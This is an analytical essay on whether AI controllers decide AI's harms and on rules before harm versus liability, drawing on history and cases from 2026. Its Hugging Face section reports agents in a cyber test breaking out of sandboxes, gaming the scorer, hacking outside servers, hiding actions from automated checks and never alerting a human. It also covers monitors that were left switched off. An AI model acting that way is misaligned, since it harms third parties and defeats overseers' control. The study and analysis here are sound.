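# Misuse of powerful AI by those who control it, and the case for legal limits before harm occurs

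## The two questions and where they come from

The controllers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system misuse it when they direct it to be used in a way that is harmful and also unlawful or illegitimate. A controller is a person or body with the authority or practical power to decide what the system learns in training, who may use it, and for what purposes. Controllers include the leadership of a company that builds AI and a government or military command that runs its own system, but not customers who pay for access.

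Debate about this kind of misuse centers on two questions. The first is causal. Does control of a highly capable AI system determine whether the system does good or harm? If so, the intentions of a few executives and officials matter more than any property of the machine. The second is legal. Should binding rules constrain controllers before any harm has occurred, or should courts deal with harm afterward? The questions are separate, since someone could answer yes to the first and still prefer to leave harm to the courts. People often conflate them because someone who fears a tyrant equipped with AI will probably want to restrain him in advance.

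The systems in dispute are very strong in some fields and uneven in others. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the help of the company's model Claude, and two organisations specialising in machine-checked mathematics certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's systems could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the research nonprofit METR, found that such capabilities were also becoming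 harder to measure. The systems do less well at work that depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Who controls a frontier model

A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or images and produces text or some other output. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the output for each input. An agent is a model together with software that lets it act. The software gives the model a goal, carries out the step the model proposes, such as running a program or sending a message, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the job is finished. A chatbot that explains a tax form only produces text, but the same model works as an agent when it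 is connected to a browser and a bank account and told to file the return. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them.

Control starts with training. The developer's staff choose the data, then run further rounds in which the model is rewarded for some outputs and not for others. These choices shape what the finished model will do, what it will refuse and whose instructions take priority. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a case from 2022 in which researchers took a system for designing medicines, which penalised toxic molecules, and altered it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers only had to change the sign of the reward, without improving the underlying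 chemistry software. Control of the reward decided whether the system helped or harmed, though it was a narrow tool with a single score to maximise. A general-purpose model has no single setting that would do this, and its developers cannot be sure that it has learned exactly what they meant to teach.

The finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and can train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Most leading developers therefore keep the file to themselves. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists that month's main releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and customers can download none of them. Baidu, a Chinese company, published the weights of a lower-cost model in the same month, as PYMNTS noted in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A developer cannot recall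 the copies after publishing the weights. A thief who steals the weights gains the same practical power over one copy, which blurs the line between controller and outsider a little, but he still counts as an outsider because he has no authority over the system.

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, customers send requests over the internet to computers that the developer runs or rents, and the developer decides whom to admit and with what safeguards. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic reserves it mainly for organisations that pass a verification programme. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, to approved security customers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026)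 argues that the providers of general-purpose models have far more leverage over misuse than the businesses that build products on them, because providers decide when to release a capability and who gets it. But these safeguards only restrict customers, since the developer can build a version without them.

In daily use, several parties share control of a model. The developer sets the limits it works within and can change them, a business customer writes its standing instructions, and an individual user types requests. A government may be another customer, but it may also have a say at earlier stages, by law or by agreement. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) explains that developers in the United States voluntarily let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release.

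Controllers also have considerable say over what everyone else knows. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They concluded that progress there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, while OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can do little to resolve the difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. That may well be a good reason, but the public still depends on the company for the facts needed to judge it.

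### Misuse, loss of control and accident

An AI system can do harm in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. One of these is misuse by controllers. Suppose a president orders a security agency to use an AI system to search the whole country's private messages and pick out opponents for arrest, and the system does exactly what the agency asks.

Misuse by outsiders is harmful use by people who have access to a system but no authority over it. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a reported case in which attackers, most likely a group backed by the Chinese state, used agents built on Claude for cyber-espionage. The state presumably behind the operation was an outsider because it had no authority over Claude, though it could control another system.

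Loss of control occurs when a system acts against its controller's intentions and the controller cannot stop or correct it. One example would be a model that copied itself to computers beyond its developer's reach and kept running after it was ordered to shut down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but this met only part of the definition because OpenAI could still step in. An accident requires neither a malicious user nor a system whose aims conflict with its owner's. For example, an employee might upload the weights of a dangerous model to a public website by mistake.

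Hendrycks and colleagues divide the field differently, into malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and "rogue AIs". Under malicious use they put both the terrorist who wants a pathogen and the regime that wants permanent surveillance. Grouping the two is sensible for some purposes, since both intend harm, but it hides a conflict that matters for law. Restricting access to the most dangerous models, one of their remedies for bioterrorism, would keep the terrorist out but leave those models in the hands of the few who already control them.

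### From Wiener's governing machine to the present dispute

The idea that the danger of a calculating machine lies in its users is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), developed it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He was replying to Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed his earlier book on cybernetics in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect data on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and calculate how events would probably develop. He used game theory, the mathematics of players who each plan against the others. A state with such a machine, he reasoned, would be the best-informed player in every game and could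 offer all the others a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation.

Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. He argued that human affairs resemble a game whose rules change during play, and cited the Gallup poll's trouble in the 1948 American election. He thought prediction would be stable only if the population was ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or willing to hand its decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges.

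Wiener agreed that the machine was alarming. He thought the real danger was that a person or a group would use such machines to "increase their control over the rest of the human race", since the machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to seize control on its own. Political leaders might also, without any machine, govern by techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. Wiener thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing something like this.

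Wiener discounted the threat from autonomous machines because a machine could not yet take account of the vast range of probability in human situations. This weakness, he wrote, was what "saves us so far" from domination by it. Better machines therefore weaken his claim that machines were no threat in themselves, and they add urgency to his warning that people may use machines to dominate other people. A few pages later, he compared a machine that can learn to a djinnee in a bottle, since it need not make the decisions that people would have made or would accept. Citing him for the view that only the human user matters leaves out his concern about the machines themselves.

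Sixty years after the revised edition, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek (2014) assigned the two questions to different periods. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article prompted by a Hollywood film, they wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They gave no date for the change from one period to the other, but tied it to an idea of the mathematician Irving Good, who suggested in 1965 that machines of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design.

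Their sentence leaves out what happens if people do learn to control such machines. It then matters again who those people are, and more than before, since the machines can do more. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend, yet still puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The figure comes from gut estimates and a simple model that uses gut estimates as input, so it carries little weight as a forecast. The reasoning behind it is sounder than the number. Aligning AI with its controllers' aims offers no protection if those aims are bad.

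Concentration of power, in which a few people can impose their decisions on many others without effective checks, is different from catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that AI may shift power towards a few organisations while working as its operators intend. But it says that the stronger versions of the argument must also explain how this influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It adds that wide access to powerful systems is not automatically safe either.

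The present dispute is more about what follows from the possibility that people will misuse AI than about whether they might. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the views of speakers on AI risk into chains of argument. Eight speakers argue roughly that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, that the harm they create therefore comes from human decisions they enable or amplify, and that danger to civilisation thus originates with human misuse and not with autonomous AI. Seven argue that centralised AI would give a few organisations or states the means to monitor and subjugate whole populations, perhaps permanently. One can accept the second argument and reject the first. According to the paper, the crux is whether human misuse displaces the risk from autonomous systems or compounds it. The answer depends heavily on whether AI systems are mere tools, and that premise is harder to grant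 for agents than it was for the computers Wiener knew.

### Rules before harm and liability after it

An early legal constraint is a binding rule that takes effect before the harm it is meant to prevent. It may be a licence that a company needs to train or release a certain kind of system. It may also be a duty, such as to test a model, guard its weights or report dangerous incidents, or a ban on a particular use or kind of system. Liability, by contrast, applies after someone has been injured. If the injured person shows that the defendant caused the injury and, under many rules, was at fault, a court orders compensation.

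The two types differ in when the law can act. A company that trains a model without a required licence breaks the law when training starts, even if nobody is ever harmed. Under a pure liability rule, nobody has a claim until someone is harmed. The prospect of paying damages still gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand, but how strong a reason depends on whether victims can find out what happened, whether a court can enforce its judgment, and whether the company has enough money to cover the loss. Road law uses both types, with speed limits for every driver and damages for people injured by careless ones. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommend safety regulation and restricted access alongside legal liability for developers. A voluntary agreement, such as the American screening arrangement, belongs to neither type, because a company that withdraws from it breaks no law.

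Lawmakers also have to decide when to act. Early on they know little about a technology's effects, and later the technology may be hard to change. So people who agree about where the danger lies can still disagree about when to legislate.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks control is decisive and considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. TVW quotes his view that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". That remark does not address whether law should come early. TVW also reports an objection from sceptics of AI doom that alarm about such scenarios could produce regulation which favours the technology giants over smaller competitors. A person who held both views could answer yes to the question about control and no to the question about early law, because he thinks licences would strengthen the companies that worry him.

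The reverse combination is at least as common. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, told TVW that building superintelligence with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". On this view, the builder's good character is no safeguard, because no builder would control the result. Some politicians conclude that the law should step in. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress from Arizona, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But not everyone who fears losing control calls for legislation. Ansari was responding to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, and Common Dreams reports that he directed his own appeal to the industry.

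## Does whoever controls the system decide whether it helps or harms?

The claim that an AI system is only as good or bad as whoever controls it rests on three premises:

1. An AI system does what its controller directs.
2. The same capability can serve good or bad ends.
3. The controller's choice, more than competition or institutions, selects the end.

The controller determines whether the system helps or harms if the system follows orders, the technology does not push every owner in the same direction, and rivals and governments leave the controller enough choice. One way to test this is to imagine giving the same system to a different controller and changing nothing else. If all three conditions hold, the result should change with the new controller's aims. If any of them fails, the result will not change much.

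### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence that systems don't always do what their controllers direct comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company wanted to know what its models could do so that it could design suitable safeguards before releasing them. It switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test because they would have hidden the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

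The agents got round both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.) About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In the following days they also broke into part of OpenAI's own research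 network.

Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this. Under their instructions, the agents could use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used another route. But OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the effort was wasted, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its flag.

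Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that hacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and Wijk and colleagues found none that had concluded it was part of its task, so a misunderstanding does not explain the attack. A few agents declined to take part. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, and none tried to alert a human.

Taken literally, the premise is false. A defender can reply that OpenAI was careless rather than powerless, and considerable evidence supports this. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test run in which agents were using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signals that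 the company missed or failed to act on. Training had also encouraged the behaviour by rewarding some agents after they got round a restriction, which makes a model more likely to do so again.

The missing safeguards matter even more to this reply. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of danger, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In an evaluation OpenAI later built, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the standing instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and wrote "should have" in the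 blog post it published the same day.

This is a strong reply, but it shows only that the controller's decisions affected what the system did, while the original premise was that the system did what the controller directed. OpenAI was trying to make its models safer, and a rival with worse intentions but better monitoring might have had no break-in. If carelessness explains the incident, the controller's competence mattered more than its aims, and replacing one well-meaning leadership with another would not have helped unless the new one monitored its agents more closely.

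The reply also assumes that a controller who can stop a system will know when to do so. OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time, but it did not link them to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Most of the attacking agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

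Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the blame belongs to OpenAI's procedures and how much to the model. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, under an agreement that left its safeguards and its response out of scope. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long records. The evidence of carelessness therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. The company has some reason to prefer that diagnosis, because better procedures can fix carelessness, though it also had reason to keep quiet about ignored alerts. Carelessness at one company is also an incomplete explanation, since Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Most likely, both the models and OpenAI's procedures failed, because the models pursued a score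 by means OpenAI had forbidden, and OpenAI had left off the safeguards that would probably have caught them.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks the premise would fail for stronger systems. Writing in the online magazine Persuasion, he argues that superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives, not a tool, and would therefore pose the ultimate principal-agent problem. Economists use that term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests instead of their own. The behavior of the July agents only partly supports his argument. They went far beyond their instructions, but they did so for the sake of a test that OpenAI had set them, and almost all their attempts at concealment were aimed at automated checks rather than people. This shows that a system can pursue an assigned goal by forbidden means, but not that it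 has lasting aims opposed to those of its controller.

### Are tools neutral?

It seems much harder to deny that the same capability can serve good or bad ends. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them. Gold (2026) recounts in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to a group of partners who would use it to secure critical software, because the same skill would have been so useful to attackers.

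The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the general idea behind this premise in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He argued that a design can settle a political question before anyone decides how to use the object. His most famous example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Drawing on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black people, who often depended on public transport, away from his parks and beaches. Later scholars have disputed the story. Bernward Joerges pointed out in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the parkways were closed to buses anyway.

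Winner's argument does not depend on the Moses example, and his example of the tomato harvester supports it better because no one set out to ruin small farmers. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes in a single pass, but it cost so much that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. The machine would have favoured large farms whatever the motives of the farmers who bought it.

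Winner also thought that some technologies require a particular political order, or at least fit one much better than others. His clearest example was the atomic bomb. Any state that has one needs a strict and secretive chain of command to keep it safe, even if the state is otherwise democratic. If advanced AI is like this, changing who controls it will matter less than the premise suggests, because every controller will end up running a similar kind of organisation.

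The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the opposite view in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014). He argued that values belong to people, who express them in their decisions, and that objects don't contain any. He asked where in a drawing of Moses's bridge one could point to the value. The drawing shows the bridge's height, but no prejudice. If the bridge kept buses out, the prejudice was Moses's, and he used the bridge to act on it. Pitt could similarly argue that we should praise or blame researchers' choice to develop the tomato harvester and farmers' choice to buy it.

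Pitt may well be right about where values lie, but the argument about control depends on a technology's effects changing when its controller changes. Winner's examples cast doubt on this, whether or not a bridge can have politics. A low bridge keeps blocking tall vehicles after its planner has died and his successors have come to regret it, until someone pays to rebuild it. A controller inherits the consequences of earlier people's choices, and the important question is how hard they are to undo.

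By this measure, AI is mixed. A developer can retrain a model, change its standing instructions or remove its safeguards far more easily than a city can raise its bridges, so a new controller can redirect it quickly. The industry around the model is less flexible. Miotti points out that one company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, that one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them, and that the largest data centres use as much power as a small city. These requirements favour a few large organisations, whatever their aims. But unlike Winner's bomb, which needs a strict chain of command because of what it does, frontier AI needs a large organisation mostly because it is expensive, and costs can fall. Miotti thinks that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence may be too small to monitor, and that smaller groups could eventually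 build it too.

Whoever controls the system decides whether it helps or harms, in the sense that they can use the same capability for very different purposes. But some purposes may be easier to achieve than others, and the technology's existence may itself change how power is distributed.

### Harm without a misuser

The main objection to the third premise comes from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's 2019 essay for the website Lawfare, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argued that people who discuss misuse and accidents consider only the last step before the harm, where someone abused a technology or a machine malfunctioned, and so miss structural risk, which arises from the competitive and political conditions in which people build and use AI. Under bad enough conditions, reasonable people can cause a disaster without misusing anything.

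One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected the woman early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project. In a second example, if AI made it easier to find a country's hidden nuclear missiles, that country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and become more willing to strike first in a crisis, even if neither side wanted a war.

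A simple calculation shows how competition can override good intentions. Suppose that an extra month of safety testing would lower a developer's chance of winning a market by Δp, and that the developer values winning at V. Suppose also that the test would prevent expected harm worth D, of which the developer would itself bear only a share s. If it considers only its own interests, it will skip the test whenever

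V × Δp > s × D.

In a hypothetical case, a market is worth $10 billion, and delaying release by a month to test a model lowers the developer's chance of winning that market by five percentage points. The test therefore costs the developer $500 million on average. If the test would prevent $2 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear a tenth, testing saves the developer only $200 million, so it releases the model untested. This leaves the world worse off overall, because most of what the developer would lose by waiting would go to a rival, while the harm is a loss to the world. If the same developer is so far ahead that the delay lowers its chance by only one percentage point, the test costs $100 million and the developer runs it. The longer lead changes the decision, even though the people in charge are no better than before.

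The calculation also provides the best reply to Zwetsloot and Dafoe. If a controller cares as much about harm to strangers as about harm to the company, s is 1, and the full $2 billion outweighs the $500 million even in a close race. Competition makes caution more expensive but still possible. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI paused one kind of training for the models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, which it says significantly set back its research. And because only a few companies are at the frontier, each one's pace adds to the pressure on the others.

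This reply is weaker than it seems. A scrupulous developer that tests for longer may lose to a less scrupulous one that does not, which then makes the later decisions. Good aims at one company change the outcome only if it is far enough ahead or its rivals slow down too. OpenAI's pause is weak evidence of how much freedom controllers normally have, because it followed a public attack on another company, and state prosecutors were investigating by the time OpenAI explained itself. The July incident is not clear evidence for the structural view either. Neither of OpenAI's August publications attributes the ignored alerts to commercial pressure, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how the company responded. Whether a controller's choice matters more than competition therefore depends on the state of the race, so the third premise is too general as stated.

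### Who controlled Claude Fable 5?

The third premise also sets the controller's choice against institutions, and it assumes that the controller is easy to identify. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how hard that can be. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. Mondaq's legal briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

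Fable 5, like the later Fable 5.2, was the Mythos model with extra safeguards. According to Gold, the government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way round those safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. Anthropic called the order a probable "misunderstanding" (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, 2026).

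In the last week of June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos to organisations the government had approved. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Anthropic and the government each had some control over the models. Anthropic had trained them, set their safeguards and operated the computers they ran on. The government had the legal authority to bar people from using the models, including Fable 5, but the published accounts give no sign that it could make Fable 5 do anything.

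Even responsibility for the shutdown is hard to assign to either the government or Anthropic alone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown, so Anthropic itself cut off American customers. Anthropic said that the scope of the order left it no other choice. It might in theory have sorted its users by nationality, but many requests reach a model through other companies' software, and the developer may not know who sent them. Miotti writes that the controls forced the company to act, and in practice he is probably right, because the government created the problem and a shutdown was the only quick solution.

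Someone who thinks that control is decisive could answer that the government and Anthropic controlled the system jointly and together settled what happened. That makes the claim trivial, because an outcome always depends on everyone who has a say in it. The original claim was useful because it identified particular people whose intentions the public should worry about. Here the order was directed at foreigners and Anthropic wanted to sell its product, so the outcome matched neither side's declared aim. A chief executive with different values would have received the same order.

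The episode does give the claim some support, though, because a decision by a few officials took a leading model out of use worldwide for more than two weeks. Gold reports that the risks Anthropic and the government worked on were never disclosed, so it is difficult to say whether the officials did good or harm. The White House had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI said that this sort of government access process should not become the long-term default.

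### Control as a condition

If people can reliably control a system, the aims of its controller and the checks on those aims matter greatly. Control is reliable when the system does what its controller directs and, if it doesn't, the controller notices in time and can stop it. Hawking and his co-authors made a similar point in 2014, when they separated the question of who controls AI from whether anyone can control it.

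No controller can take this condition for granted, because it can lapse as systems improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t).

C<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C<sub>control</sub> for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. Neither has an agreed unit, so the formula cannot produce a number, and a growing gap between the two does not prove that control has become inadequate. The formula is still a useful reminder that safeguards that worked on last year's models may not work on this year's. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested and validated.

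OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, to stay within the permissions they were given and to stop when a task turns out to be broken. This should make a repeat of July's attack on Hugging Face less likely, but even if it works, it offers little protection against an order from the company's leaders. Several of the agents that hesitated in July did so because nobody had authorised the attack. One of them noted that the user had approved an attack only on the test server. If OpenAI had named Hugging Face as the target, that objection would not have applied. A small minority of agents called the attack unethical and refused to join. Some of them might have refused a direct order too, but the investigators did not test this.

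A controller with bad aims would therefore do more harm with a reliable system than with an unruly one, just as a controller with good aims would do more good. Because the system itself would resist little, preventing misuse would depend mostly on people who can find out what the controller is doing and have the power to stop it. In June the Commerce Department had that power over Anthropic. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute to set the process so that officials would have to follow rules too.

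## What counts as misuse when the controller makes or interprets the rules

Rules constrain officials only if someone else can decide whether the officials have broken them. Misuse is therefore harder to define for a government than for most companies. A company director who uses a model to steal a rival's designs breaks a law that other people wrote and a court will interpret. A government can change the law, and its own lawyers often decide in private what the existing law allows.

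The definition of misuse by a controller, as harmful use that is also unlawful or illegitimate, draws on three standards:

- Breach of law: the use violates a law in force at the time.
- Breach of legitimate authority: nobody with the right to approve the use did so through a proper process, or those who approved it answer to no one, or the people subject to it never consented, even through representatives.
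- Harm: the use leaves the people it affects worse off on balance.

A use of AI counts as misuse if it does harm and breaches either law or legitimate authority. Most ordinary crimes are harmful, illegal and a breach of legitimate authority, so the choice among these three standards matters only when they give different results.

### Where the standards disagree

A surveillance programme can be lawful and still do harm. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant to buy location data from commercial brokers. Suppose the agency was right and gave the data to an AI system that followed every phone in the country and worked out who attended which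 political meetings. The agency would have broken no law, but people who suspected the programme would start to avoid meetings, and the system would wrongly flag some of those who went. It is debatable whether the agency would have had legitimate authority. Congress funds it but never voted to track everyone, and people cannot object to a programme they don't know about.

An act can also be illegal without being misuse under the definition. For example, a company's head of security might learn that criminals are about to disable the computers of several hospitals, and order an AI agent to break into the criminals' server and delete the malicious software. This is probably a crime, and nobody authorised it, but it is not misuse under the definition because it saves lives and does no harm on balance. That answer is uncomfortable because the only person who judged the danger was the one who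 wanted to act, and next time he may be wrong. Many legal systems deal with such cases through a defence of necessity, which lets someone break the law in an emergency but requires them to justify it in court afterwards.

The hardest case is a government that changes the law before it acts. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The government had already arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers crowded the building. The cabinet could then make almost anything legal. A modern version could be much less visible. A governing party might pass a law that lets an AI system remove "suspect" voters from the register and abolishes appeals against its decisions. Using the system would then break no law, and the harm to voters might only become clear after the election.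 The best argument for still calling this misuse is that a majority's authority depends on voters being able to remove it, and this majority would have used its authority to stop them.

Of the three standards, the legal one is therefore the easiest for a controller who makes the rules to escape. The controller can hide or dispute harm, but it cannot legislate harm away. Legitimate authority is the vaguest standard, but it is the only one under which the voter law was already misuse on the day it passed.

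### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent the winter of 2025–26 arguing over whether the law should be the only limit on the department's use of Claude. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department used a special version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers. Those terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The department had accepted these terms, given Anthropic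 a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel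 Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal decision on 3 March relied on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic a hostile party. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal. The military nevertheless used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according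 to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker relays.

### Who should decide?

The best argument for the department is that voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut off his money, but neither can dismiss the directors of an AI company. If a supplier can forbid what the law allows, it makes military policy without having to answer for it. Other suppliers could add their own conditions, and an officer in battle might have to know a dozen companies' terms of service.

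As an example, Michael told the court in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer would understandably not want to wait for a software company to respond.

Thayer (2026) made a careful version of the department's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to letting a vendor on which the military depends keep control over lawful military uses of its product.

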